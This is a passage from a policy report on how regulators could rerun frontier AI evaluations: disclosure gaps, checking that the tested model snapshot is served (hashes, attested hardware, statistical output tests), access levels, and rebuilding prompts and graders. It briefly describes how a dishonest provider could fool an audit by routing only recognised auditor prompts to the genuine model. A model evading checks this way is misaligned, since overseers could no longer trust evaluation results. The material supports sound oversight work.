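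Some of these gaps may come from the data collection. Reuel and colleagues took the run data from a community repository, and a contributor may have copied a score without the settings listed beside it in the original source. The 96.5% figure is therefore better evidence of what a reader can find in one place than of what developers wrote down. Many of the results also concern ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding.

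The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation, so scores could rarely be compared across organisations. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases are too few and unusual to show how often reruns in general would disagree, and a difference alone does not show which setting caused it.

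Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined a much smaller sample in more depth. They began the study after finding two scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the test's code but could not work out which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers had since changed the official scaffold's version label.

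One audit covered eight papers that introduced tests for agents and four that introduced simpler question-and-answer or coding tests. It scored each paper from 0 to 1 on five topics: the identity of the test, the scaffold and environment, the sampling settings, the cost, and the reasons for failed attempts. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the papers on simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the model, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that later changes could not affect. Only two of the twelve papers fully described the sampling settings.

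The audit found five recurring kinds of omission:

- Teams reported scores on the same test with different scaffolds and did not identify the scaffold versions ("harness drift").
- Teams ran only some of the tasks, usually to save money, without saying so or explaining their choice ("silent subsetting").
- Papers named a sampling method but left out the software that ran the model or the limit on tokens per task ("decoding underspecification").
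- Papers gave an accuracy score without its cost, so readers could not tell whether it came from one attempt or a thousand ("cost invisibility").
- Papers described the grader informally without identifying its version ("grader opacity").

The invented record has at least four of these faults. It may also have silent subsetting, since readers cannot tell whether the 100 tasks were the whole test.

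One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could have judged some papers differently. For example, they gave the original SWE-bench paper 0 for its scaffold, although it tested models without one and "not applicable" would have been a reasonable choice. Unlike model reports, the papers they read introduce tests for other people to use. That should make their authors especially careful to explain how to run the tests, so the low scores are more worrying.

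### Why developers leave details out

Researchers have suggested several reasons for these omissions. Some are good reasons for keeping information from the public, but most are much weaker when a regulator can receive it in confidence.

The most serious reason for withholding details of an evaluation is that they may be dangerous. Test items on biological weapons could help someone make one, and a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues do not expect developers to publish such material. But few of the details missing from evaluation records are dangerous, and some, such as the sampling temperature and the number of attempts per task, would be of no use to a terrorist.

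A developer could give a regulator the dangerous material through a secure channel. But even in the EU, national security law could require the developer to redact the most sensitive biology items, which a second team would need to reproduce the evaluation.

Developers may also withhold details of elicitation to protect trade secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest that these details may be commercially valuable, and a rival could learn from a good scaffold or a set of fine-tuning data. Sharing them confidentially with a regulator removes most of this risk. Some would remain if the regulator passed the material to outside experts who also worked for competitors, but the regulator could avoid choosing such experts.

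Developers may also worry that if test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training, and the test will no longer measure ability. This is a strong reason not to publish a whole test, but Reed and colleagues point out that it is a weak reason to withhold a single example. It is an even weaker reason to refuse a confidential rerun by a regulator, since the developer already has the questions. A more practical obstacle is that a developer may need permission to pass on tests that other organisations helped to make, such as Anthropic's virology tests, which came partly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

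Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive information out of a public report and receive the same credit as if it had published it, provided it shows the information to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. The statement may reassure the public that the testers did competent work, but it does not help anyone repeat the evaluation. A report that relies on such statements could get a perfect STREAM score and be less useful for a rerun than a lower-scoring report that gives the token budget and prompts.

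The value of a statement also depends on how much the third party saw and how independent it was. METR based its observations of Mythos 5.2 on API access and some information from Anthropic. It disclosed that Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a fuller view of AI-automated research at Anthropic. A regulator could use a third party's statement to decide what to request, but would still have to obtain the underlying material.

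Developers may also omit information because they have an incentive to report the conditions under which a model looks safe. For example, a model tested only with its safeguards on may seem less capable than it would after someone found a way around them. McCaslin and colleagues warn about such selective reporting, although the omissions alone do not prove it. Confidentiality does not justify selective reporting, and a regulator could check for it by asking for the results of every run.

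Time pressure is harder to deal with. Developers often prepare reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from several internal teams and outside testers. McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to add little work, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A developer that saved its configuration files and logs could also answer a regulator's questions after the release, when it had more time. But if the testers changed a prompt by hand and did not save the old version, the developer cannot provide it, even through a secure channel.

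## Getting access to the exact model that was tested

A regulator with every task and setting from the invented cyber evaluation could still get the wrong score by running the test on the wrong model. The developer needs to have kept the snapshot it tested, and the regulator needs some way to check that it is testing that same snapshot.

### One name for many versions

Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the model's weights, during training, and they may test one before training further. A helpful-only version usually has different weights from the released model because its final training was different.

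Two services running identical weights can also behave differently. The public version usually has a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and may have safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). A classifier that blocked the agent's commands would lower the score in the invented evaluation.

Under the glossary of the European Commission's Code of Practice, one model may have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. Where the Code compares models, "model" means a single version.

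The broad meaning of "the model", which covers multiple versions, suits risk assessment because a thief could steal a version that has no safeguards and was never sold. But it also lets a developer truthfully write that it tested "the model" when it ran different tests on different versions. A rerun compares new scores with the original ones, so a regulator has good reason to insist on the narrow meaning, a single version, and ask which version produced each score.

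The best-known mismatch between a tested and a released version involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta announced the model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers. Meta mentioned in the announcement that it had submitted an "experimental chat version", but it released different weights. The experimental version had ranked second, and the released one later ranked around thirtieth. Anyone who repeated the test with the public weights would have got a much worse result even without making a mistake. A difference between a preview and a released version is also one possible reason why the research group Epoch AI measured a lower mathematics score for OpenAI's o3 than OpenAI had announced.

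Outside testers who get early access can have the same problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the version the testers received no longer resembles the released one.

Models can also change after release. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses where software can reach a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier ones, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

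Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which many companies host. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed none. A regulator may therefore find that models change less often on a frontier developer's own service than on a reseller's. However, the method can detect changes only where a service returns the probabilities behind its answers, and many services do not.

### Version names, hashes and attested hardware

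The simplest evidence of a model's identity is its version string, a precise name that often includes a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The string is free and probably right in most cases, since a developer that knowingly misled the AI Office would risk a fine. However, it shows only which model the provider claims to be serving.

A provider can redirect requests to another model even when they name a precise version. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) noticed a change at an endpoint run by the hosting company Together AI. The company stated in its public changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A tester who missed the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

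Asking the model what it is does not help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could often name their family or developer, but answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers could also make a model claim a false identity by putting one in its system prompt.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, gives much stronger evidence, because changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. If the developer recorded the hash of the weights when it ran the invented evaluation, the regulator could compute the hash of the file it receives and compare the two. A match would show that the files are, for all practical purposes, identical. The developer could publish the hash without revealing the weights.

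A hash of the weights does not cover the system prompt, the classifiers or the software that runs the model. The developer could hash those files too and list all the hashes in the evaluation record. A hash can also change when the model's behaviour does not, for example when an engineer saves the same weights in a different file format.

Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. A hash computed after the regulator asks for it could belong to any file, so the developer has to record the hash when it runs the test, preferably somewhere it cannot change the record later. And a regulator that uses the model over the internet cannot tell whether the server has loaded the file with the matching hash.

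Hardware attestation can prove that the model being run is the one that was tested. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware measures what is loaded there, in effect by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash in the evaluation record. If the measurement includes the system prompt and serving software as well as the weights, the proof covers them too.

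In a test by Cai and colleagues, this protection only slightly slowed a small model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by about 16%. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so its slowdown could be different.

Attestation requires the developer's cooperation and moves some of the trust to the chip manufacturer. The regulator also needs to know what the measured software does, which means inspecting its code or relying on someone who has. Attestation can prove only what is running now. The developer can prove which model was originally tested only if it ran that test on attested hardware too.

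Developers may already be installing suitable equipment. The Code calls for its signatories to protect unpublished weights from theft, using attested trusted execution environments "as appropriate". A regulator could ask a developer to use the same equipment to prove a model's identity.

Zero-knowledge proofs would, in principle, remove the need to trust the hardware, because they let a provider prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a million-token agent run would take about 84 years.

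### Comparing the outputs of two models

If nobody recorded a hash, a regulator can compare what two endpoints write. A single pair of answers proves little, since outputs vary from run to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore collect many answers to the same prompts from both endpoints and measure how far apart the two groups are:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

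Here a and a′ are two answers from one endpoint, b and b′ are two from the other, E is an average, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If the endpoints serve the same model in the same way, answers from different endpoints match as often as answers from the same endpoint, and D is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two endpoints many times and recompute D each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

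With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It often detected even brief fine-tuning, which suggests it could sometimes tell a checkpoint from the version released a little later. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

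The test's main weakness is that an honest host's answers can differ too, because the host may use another temperature or add its own system prompt without changing the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) evaluated versions of this test and another that were adjusted to tolerate such differences. Neither ever detected a host that secretly sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

Substitution on that scale could ruin an agent evaluation. If 10% of requests went to another model at random, an agent that made 30 requests would have about a 4% chance of reaching the right model every time (0.9^30). This need not be fraud. Cai and colleagues note that a provider might redirect requests because its servers are busy.

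*API-TAIL* introduces a better method. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, corrects for differences that affect all the answers, and counts those that still look unusually surprising. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

The method did worst in the case most like a regulator's, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected 10% substitution there, even with 400 requests. A complete swap would probably be easier to detect, but a regulator might still not notice that it had been given the previous release.

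Passing such a test is also weak evidence that two models are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that a pass does not certify that the seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples it compared. A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

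A statistical test may find that a model differs from the one originally evaluated, but this does not show that its score would change. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, storing the weights of Llama 3 70B at lower precision to save memory left its score on a mathematics test at about 36%. The same change cut the score of the much smaller Llama 3 8B from about 20% to 15%. The regulator should therefore find out what caused a difference before it discards the rerun.

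All these comparisons need a reference. Researchers who audit Llama endpoints can download Meta's weights. But only the developer has the weights of a closed frontier model, so the regulator would have to get its reference from the company it is checking.

The regulator could instead check the snapshot it receives against outputs saved at the time of the original test. If the developer had stored 250 short answers to 25 fixed prompts, the regulator could give the snapshot the same prompts and compare the answers using the test of Gao and colleagues. The five samples the Code requires for each evaluation are far too few for this, and long agent transcripts are hard to compare because the steps vary from run to run.

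The method in *DiFR* by Karvonen and colleagues could make better use of old transcripts. Software chooses a model's words using randomness derived from a number called a seed. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can feed in a recorded answer and check whether the copy would have chosen each token with the same seed. If the same model produced the answer, more than 98% of tokens match. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly identify a copy whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

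Karvonen and colleagues designed this method to check hosting companies, but it could also show whether the snapshot a developer supplies produced the transcripts from the original evaluation. The regulator would need the seeds, the sampling settings and a way to see the model's probabilities for each token. A developer that saved only the text would usually have lost the seeds.

A regulator doesn't need a trusted copy if it only wants to check that the model stays the same during the rerun. It can compare the endpoint's current behaviour with the endpoint's earlier behaviour. The probability-tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it cannot distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware.

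Where a service returns only text, Chauvin and colleagues instead look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which one it favors. They found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, less than the 20 business days (about four weeks) that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Since the checks are so cheap, there is little reason to run a long evaluation without them.

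### When the tested snapshot is gone

Identity checks are useless if the developer has deleted the snapshot. Developers regularly withdraw older models from their public services because running a model that few people use ties up expensive chips. They can still keep the weights, since a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is valuable but voluntary, and it may not cover the version that was tested. A helpful-only version made mainly for testing, like the one used for some of the Mythos 5.1 biology scores, may count as neither released nor in significant internal use.

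None of the EU, New York or California rules discussed so far fills this gap, since even the Code's ten-year retention period covers only documentation. Developers also have a security reason to delete some versions, because they must guard every copy they store, and a helpful-only version would be especially useful to a criminal.

The Code at least makes surviving copies easier to find. Developers must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. A regulator could ask for the relevant entries before accepting that a snapshot is gone.

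A snapshot can still matter long after the developer retires it. Under the Code, a developer can avoid some duties for a new model, including outside evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already had a full risk assessment. If the reference model were the one in the invented evaluation, the case for the new model's safety would rest partly on the 62% result, and nobody could rerun the test that produced it without the snapshot.

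If the snapshot really is gone, the regulator has several imperfect options:

- It can regrade the saved transcripts. This can expose grading mistakes, but it cannot show what the model would have done with a better prompt or a larger budget.
- It can run the test on the closest surviving versions from before and after. If they solve 60 and 64 of the 100 tasks, the reported 62 is plausible. If they solve 40 and 75, the comparison says little.
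- It can ask the developer to repeat the final training from an earlier checkpoint. This is expensive, and the result would be a similar model with different weights.
- It can test the version now on sale, but the result would be weak evidence about the old report.

The regulator would also have to decide how to treat the loss. A missing snapshot does not prove that the score was wrong, and the developer may not have broken any rule by deleting it. But a developer that can supply neither the snapshot nor an independent reproduction would struggle to show that its evaluation is reproducible, as the Code requires. The AI Office can reduce this risk by asking about the snapshot when it receives the Model Report, while the model is still new.

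### How much access a rerun needs

Once a regulator has located the right snapshot, it has to agree with the developer on how to use it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the Code's standards of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

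| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information provided | What it offers a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and read outputs, including from checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and can switch classifiers off | System prompt; brief statements about the developer's own tests | The right snapshot, but many settings left to guess |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators can also see token probabilities, control sampling and fine-tune the model on their own data | Sampling settings; detailed evaluation methods | Matching settings and better identity checks |
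| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can also see and change the model's internal workings | Design of the agent scaffold; full internal reports and transcripts | Most of what is needed to rebuild the test |

A rerun combines model access from one level with information from another. To repeat the invented evaluation, the regulator only has to send text to the right snapshot and read the replies, which is AL1 access. But the information it needs, such as the scaffold's design and the full transcripts, appears only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so a regulator could ask for limited access to the model and extensive information about the test. This would also avoid the greatest risk to the developer's weights, although the transcripts would need careful protection.

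All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs stable access to a model after newer versions have replaced it, but none of their levels specifies how long that access should last. For a regulator that opens an inquiry a year after a release, the duration of access may matter more than its depth.

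### Where to run the model

The most convenient arrangement is a pinned API, where the developer promises to keep one snapshot available under one name. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the regulator can start quickly. But the developer controls which model the name refers to and could see the test items as they arrive. Under the Code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent external evaluators without permission. The European Commission can also require developers to switch off logging of its own access, but in both cases the regulator has to trust them to comply.

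Working on the developer's premises allows closer inspection. The regulator's staff could themselves compute the hash of the weights, watch an engineer load the file, and use internal tools the developer would not open to the internet. The risk of theft stays low because nothing leaves the building. However, the regulator would depend on the developer's computers and staff, and it might have to load its secret test items onto machines the developer controls.

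Holding a copy of the weights gives a regulator the most independence. The developer cannot change the model, watch the test or withdraw access, and the regulator can repeat the evaluation years later. It can also use its copy as the reference for statistical tests. This is conceivable in the EU because the Commission can request access to weights, though "access" need not mean a copy to keep.

This independence creates a serious security risk. One attacker the Code describes is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A regulator with copies of several developers' models would be an even more attractive target than any one developer. It would also need enough chips to run the models, and the developers' serving software if it wanted to reproduce their conditions. This is probably too much risk and expense for a single disputed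 score.

A secure enclave, built on the same kind of attested hardware, is a compromise. The developer loads the weights, the regulator loads the test items, and neither can read what the other loaded. The hardware confirms which model is running. The regulator gets much of the independence it would have if it held the weights, and the weights stay nearly as safe as they would behind an API.

Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Agent evaluations are especially awkward because the target computers must either fit inside the enclave or communicate with it securely. Until testing in enclaves becomes routine, a regulator could run the test through a pinned API and send staff to the developer's premises to check the hash. That would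 confirm that the developer still has the right file, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word that the API was using it.

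## Rebuilding the test items, prompts and graders

A regulator with the right model snapshot still needs a test to run on it. If the developer has supplied only a description of the test, the regulator's team must choose the questions, write the prompt, decide how to interpret each reply, and choose a human or automated grader.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, rebuilt eight published cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in total, both as their documentation described them and as their released code ran them. They noted where the two disagreed and made their own choice where neither settled a point. They then compared different choices on ten models and found that a single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Anyone rebuilding a private test described only in a model report would probably have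 to guess even more.

### Choosing the items

A description of the test items is rarely enough to identify them. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the company tested hacking ability on more than 100 publicly available "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The card explains how OpenAI chose the challenges but does not list them, so another team could apply the same criteria and end up with a harder set.

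Naming a public benchmark doesn't fully identify the test items either. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. Leaving out 23 problems would change the score by less than five points, but other gaps are much larger. Of the 47,910 questions reported for SecBench, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues rebuilt, only 3,000 were released, and only 661 of those were in English.

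### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes the company's version of the test in two sentences and a chart.

| Part of the test | What OpenAI's description gives | What a second team would have to guess or request |
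|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio | The questions and their images |
| Answer format | Multiple choice with one answer to select | The number and order of the options |
| Prompt | Nothing | The wording, and any worked examples |
| Reading the answer | Nothing | How to treat refusals and replies that name two options |
| Comparison | An average human score of 40% | Which format the humans answered |

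The answer format changed how the models compared. In OpenAI's single-answer version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better at virology than the old one. SecureBio later published its recommended method, in which the model must select every correct option and no others. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% in that format, and suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure.

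A full set of correct options is much harder to guess than a single correct answer. With five options, a random guess would find the single correct answer 20% of the time, but the right set only about 3% of the time (one of 31 possible sets).

Scores in one format can't be converted into scores in the other, since 59% in the first corresponded to both 44% and 35% in the second. OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, which may account for some of the gap. But if OpenAI had left out the words "single select", a second team would probably have followed SecureBio's published method, scored o3 at 44% and not known why OpenAI's figure was 15 points higher.

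OpenAI made the opposite format change to another biology test, converting 108 multiple-choice questions from the public dataset ProtocolQA into short-answer questions. The card explains this clearly, but a team that downloaded the dataset would still have to rewrite the questions and decide which free-text answers to accept.

### The wording of the prompt

The best-known case of one test giving several scores dates from 2023 and involves MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far below the figure in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test on the same models:

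| Model | Original makers' code | Stanford's code (HELM) | EleutherAI's code, used by the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under two implementations and lost to it under the third. All three prompts included five worked examples and differed only in details such as whether the word "Choices" appeared above the options.

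The implementations differed more in how they obtained an answer. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other word was more probable. Stanford's code had the model generate text and marked anything but the correct letter as wrong. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it. Hugging Face did not vary these features one at a time, so it could not determine how much each affected the scores. Volunteers later updated EleutherAI's code to match the original results.

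Developers also chose their own prompting methods for MMLU. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says this made their scores hard to compare.

Current models are less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found four different prompts, two of which told the model to think step by step. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Separately, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores for top models and the developers'. A regulator could probably rerun this kind of test successfully without knowing the prompt.

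*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. The researchers altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and tested two commercial models from 2025. The table gives the average fall in score across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst version for each kind of alteration.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
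|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

A team working from a description will paraphrase the prompts and change their layout but is unlikely to fill them with typos, so the lower rows are the better guide. These figures probably overstate the effect on a careful rerun, because they come from the worst version of each kind and include chance variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

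With reasoning switched on, the effect of prompt wording can almost disappear. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, detailed instructions from an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. But scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, and dangerous-capability tests are most informative when the model fails some items.

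If the documentation omits the prompt, a strong reasoning model might score a few points lower when someone reproduces a multiple-choice test. That difference matters when a score is as close to its threshold as Mythos 5.1's was on one of Anthropic's biology tasks.

### Reading the answer out of the reply

A model seldom answers a multiple-choice question with only a letter. It might write, "Answer: B. Actually, B ignores the control sample, so it must be C." A program that looks for the letter after "Answer:" would record B, while one that takes the last letter mentioned would record C.

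Testers often combine several such rules. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a program tries five text patterns in a fixed order and uses a sixth if none of them matches. A small AI model also reads the reply, and any letter it returns overrides the program's choice. If a developer described this procedure only as "we extracted the model's answer", a second team would have to invent its own.

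The choice of answer-extraction method usually has little effect on a score but occasionally invalidates it. Berriche and colleagues found that different extraction methods changed scores for eight of their ten models. The median change was 1.3 points and the largest was 79.7. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compares five extraction rules on five reasoning models and gives an example of a question whose final answer depended on the rule.

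Mistakes in extraction also tend to push scores down, because a program that cannot find the answer in a reply marks the reply wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching substantially lowered the measured accuracy of many of the 36 models tested, although another AI model supplied the reference verdicts. In a dangerous-capability test, this error makes a model look safer than it is. The error is easy to catch by reading some of the replies marked wrong.

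### Using a model as the grader

Developers often use an AI model to grade free-text answers. The grader's prompt contains the question, a reference answer or a rubric (a list of what earns marks), the answer to be marked, and instructions on how to give the verdict. A change to any of these may change the marks.

The effect of the grader's prompt can be small. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test in which models solve detective cases, tried five grader prompts, some with an added rubric. The grader agreed exactly with human markers on 85.2% to 87.4% of questions, depending on the prompt, and the humans agreed with one another on 88.6%. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the marking scale also has an effect, with AI graders agreeing best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

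The grading procedure can matter more than the grading model. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), an AI examiner built on GPT-5.2 marked 40 chat-based exams turn by turn and gave half of them the top grade. Claude Fable 5 then marked the complete transcripts and gave two of them the top grade. The two sets of marks matched exactly in only 35% of cases. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 mark the complete transcripts and found that the difference came from the procedure, which would be missing from a record that named only the grading model.

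Graders also differ in strictness, which common measures of agreement can hide. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks all correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. With a fixed pass mark, changing the grader could decide whether an essay passed.

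Essays are harder to mark consistently than answers with a detailed rubric, so the gaps in a biology test may be smaller. *PRBench* (2025) found that, on expert-written rubrics for professional tasks, two of three AI graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that AI graders of mathematics tended to be lenient when an answer looked plausible, and sometimes gave too many marks even when they identified the student's main error.

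To reproduce OpenAI's test of long written answers about biological threats, a regulator would need the final rubric and grader prompt, and access to a model version that OpenAI did not offer to the public. The grader was a version of o1-preview from before OpenAI added its safety measures. A biosecurity expert checked its grades, and OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the grader in response.

Even a public grader may be unavailable by the time of a rerun. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight models on a commercial service and found that four had been withdrawn within ten weeks. Replacing a retired grader with its successor is risky because the strictness can change. It did in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and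 a newer model, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the rubric and grader the same whenever they compare results, even if they have good reason to change the prompt. It also advises them to check an AI grader against human verdicts on a representative sample. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a check can correct. Running the same grader repeatedly and averaging the marks made them more stable but no more accurate.

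If the original grader is unavailable, the regulator can use its own grader to mark the developer's saved answers. Suppose the developer's grader gave those answers 62% and the regulator's gives them 55%. About seven points of any drop in the rerun would then come from the grading, provided the new grader is equally strict with the new answers. This comparison is unnecessary when a program only has to check whether the model found a secret string, as in many hacking tests.

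### Private test items

OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a set of unpublished biology questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A regulator that wants to repeat such a test can write its own questions or ask the developer for the originals, but both options have drawbacks.

A regulator that writes its own tasks runs a different test. Suppose it could draw 100 new tasks at random from the same pool as the 100 in the invented cyber evaluation. With one attempt per task, the two scores would still differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty, by chance. In practice there is no common pool, and two teams will disagree about what a typical task looks like and how to score it. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of similar tasks from different cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the same ten models ranked quite differently on the two tasks in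 each pair. The rank correlations were 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of the disagreement came from scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earned partial credit.

If the regulator uses the developer's items, it inherits any mistakes in them. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models to pick out suspicious questions, then ran an automated fact-checker on 998 of them, which marked the official answer as wrong for 238. Those questions were selected because they looked doubtful, so the error rate across the benchmarks is unknown and probably much lower. Rerunning the same items cannot reveal such errors. If eight of the 100 cyber tasks were broken and unsolvable, both teams could measure a score of 62% without noticing that the model had solved 67% of the tasks that worked.

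The developer's items are the better choice when the regulator wants to know whether the developer reported its result accurately. If both tests use the same items, any difference in score must come from the model, the settings, the grading or chance. The regulator should also have experts check the items and answer key. If the experts find errors in the key, the regulator can often correct them and recompute both scores from saved outputs.

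New items are better when the regulator doubts the test itself, or mainly wants to know whether the model is dangerous. They are also the best check on whether the model saw the developer's questions in training. A lower score on new items does not prove that it did, because the new items may be harder. The regulator can check by giving both sets to models from other developers, which are unlikely to have seen the private questions. If those models do equally well on both sets and only the developer's model does worse on the new items, exposure in training is the more likely explanation.

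### Tests of behaviour

Wording matters more in tests of what a model tends to do, such as how often it refuses a dangerous request, than in tests of what it can do. A reworded prompt can easily change whether the model treats a request as legitimate, but it cannot give the model knowledge of virology that it lacks.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 biology research requests to 19 models, with a short system prompt describing the model as a helpful research assistant. It then tried four other versions of the prompt on five of the models, using 36 of the requests. The refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

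Anthropic's models may have been steadier because of a separate filter. Nearly all their strict refusals carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think the effect comes more from the service they used to access the models than from the models' weights. A regulator that ran the same weights without that service might get a very different refusal rate.

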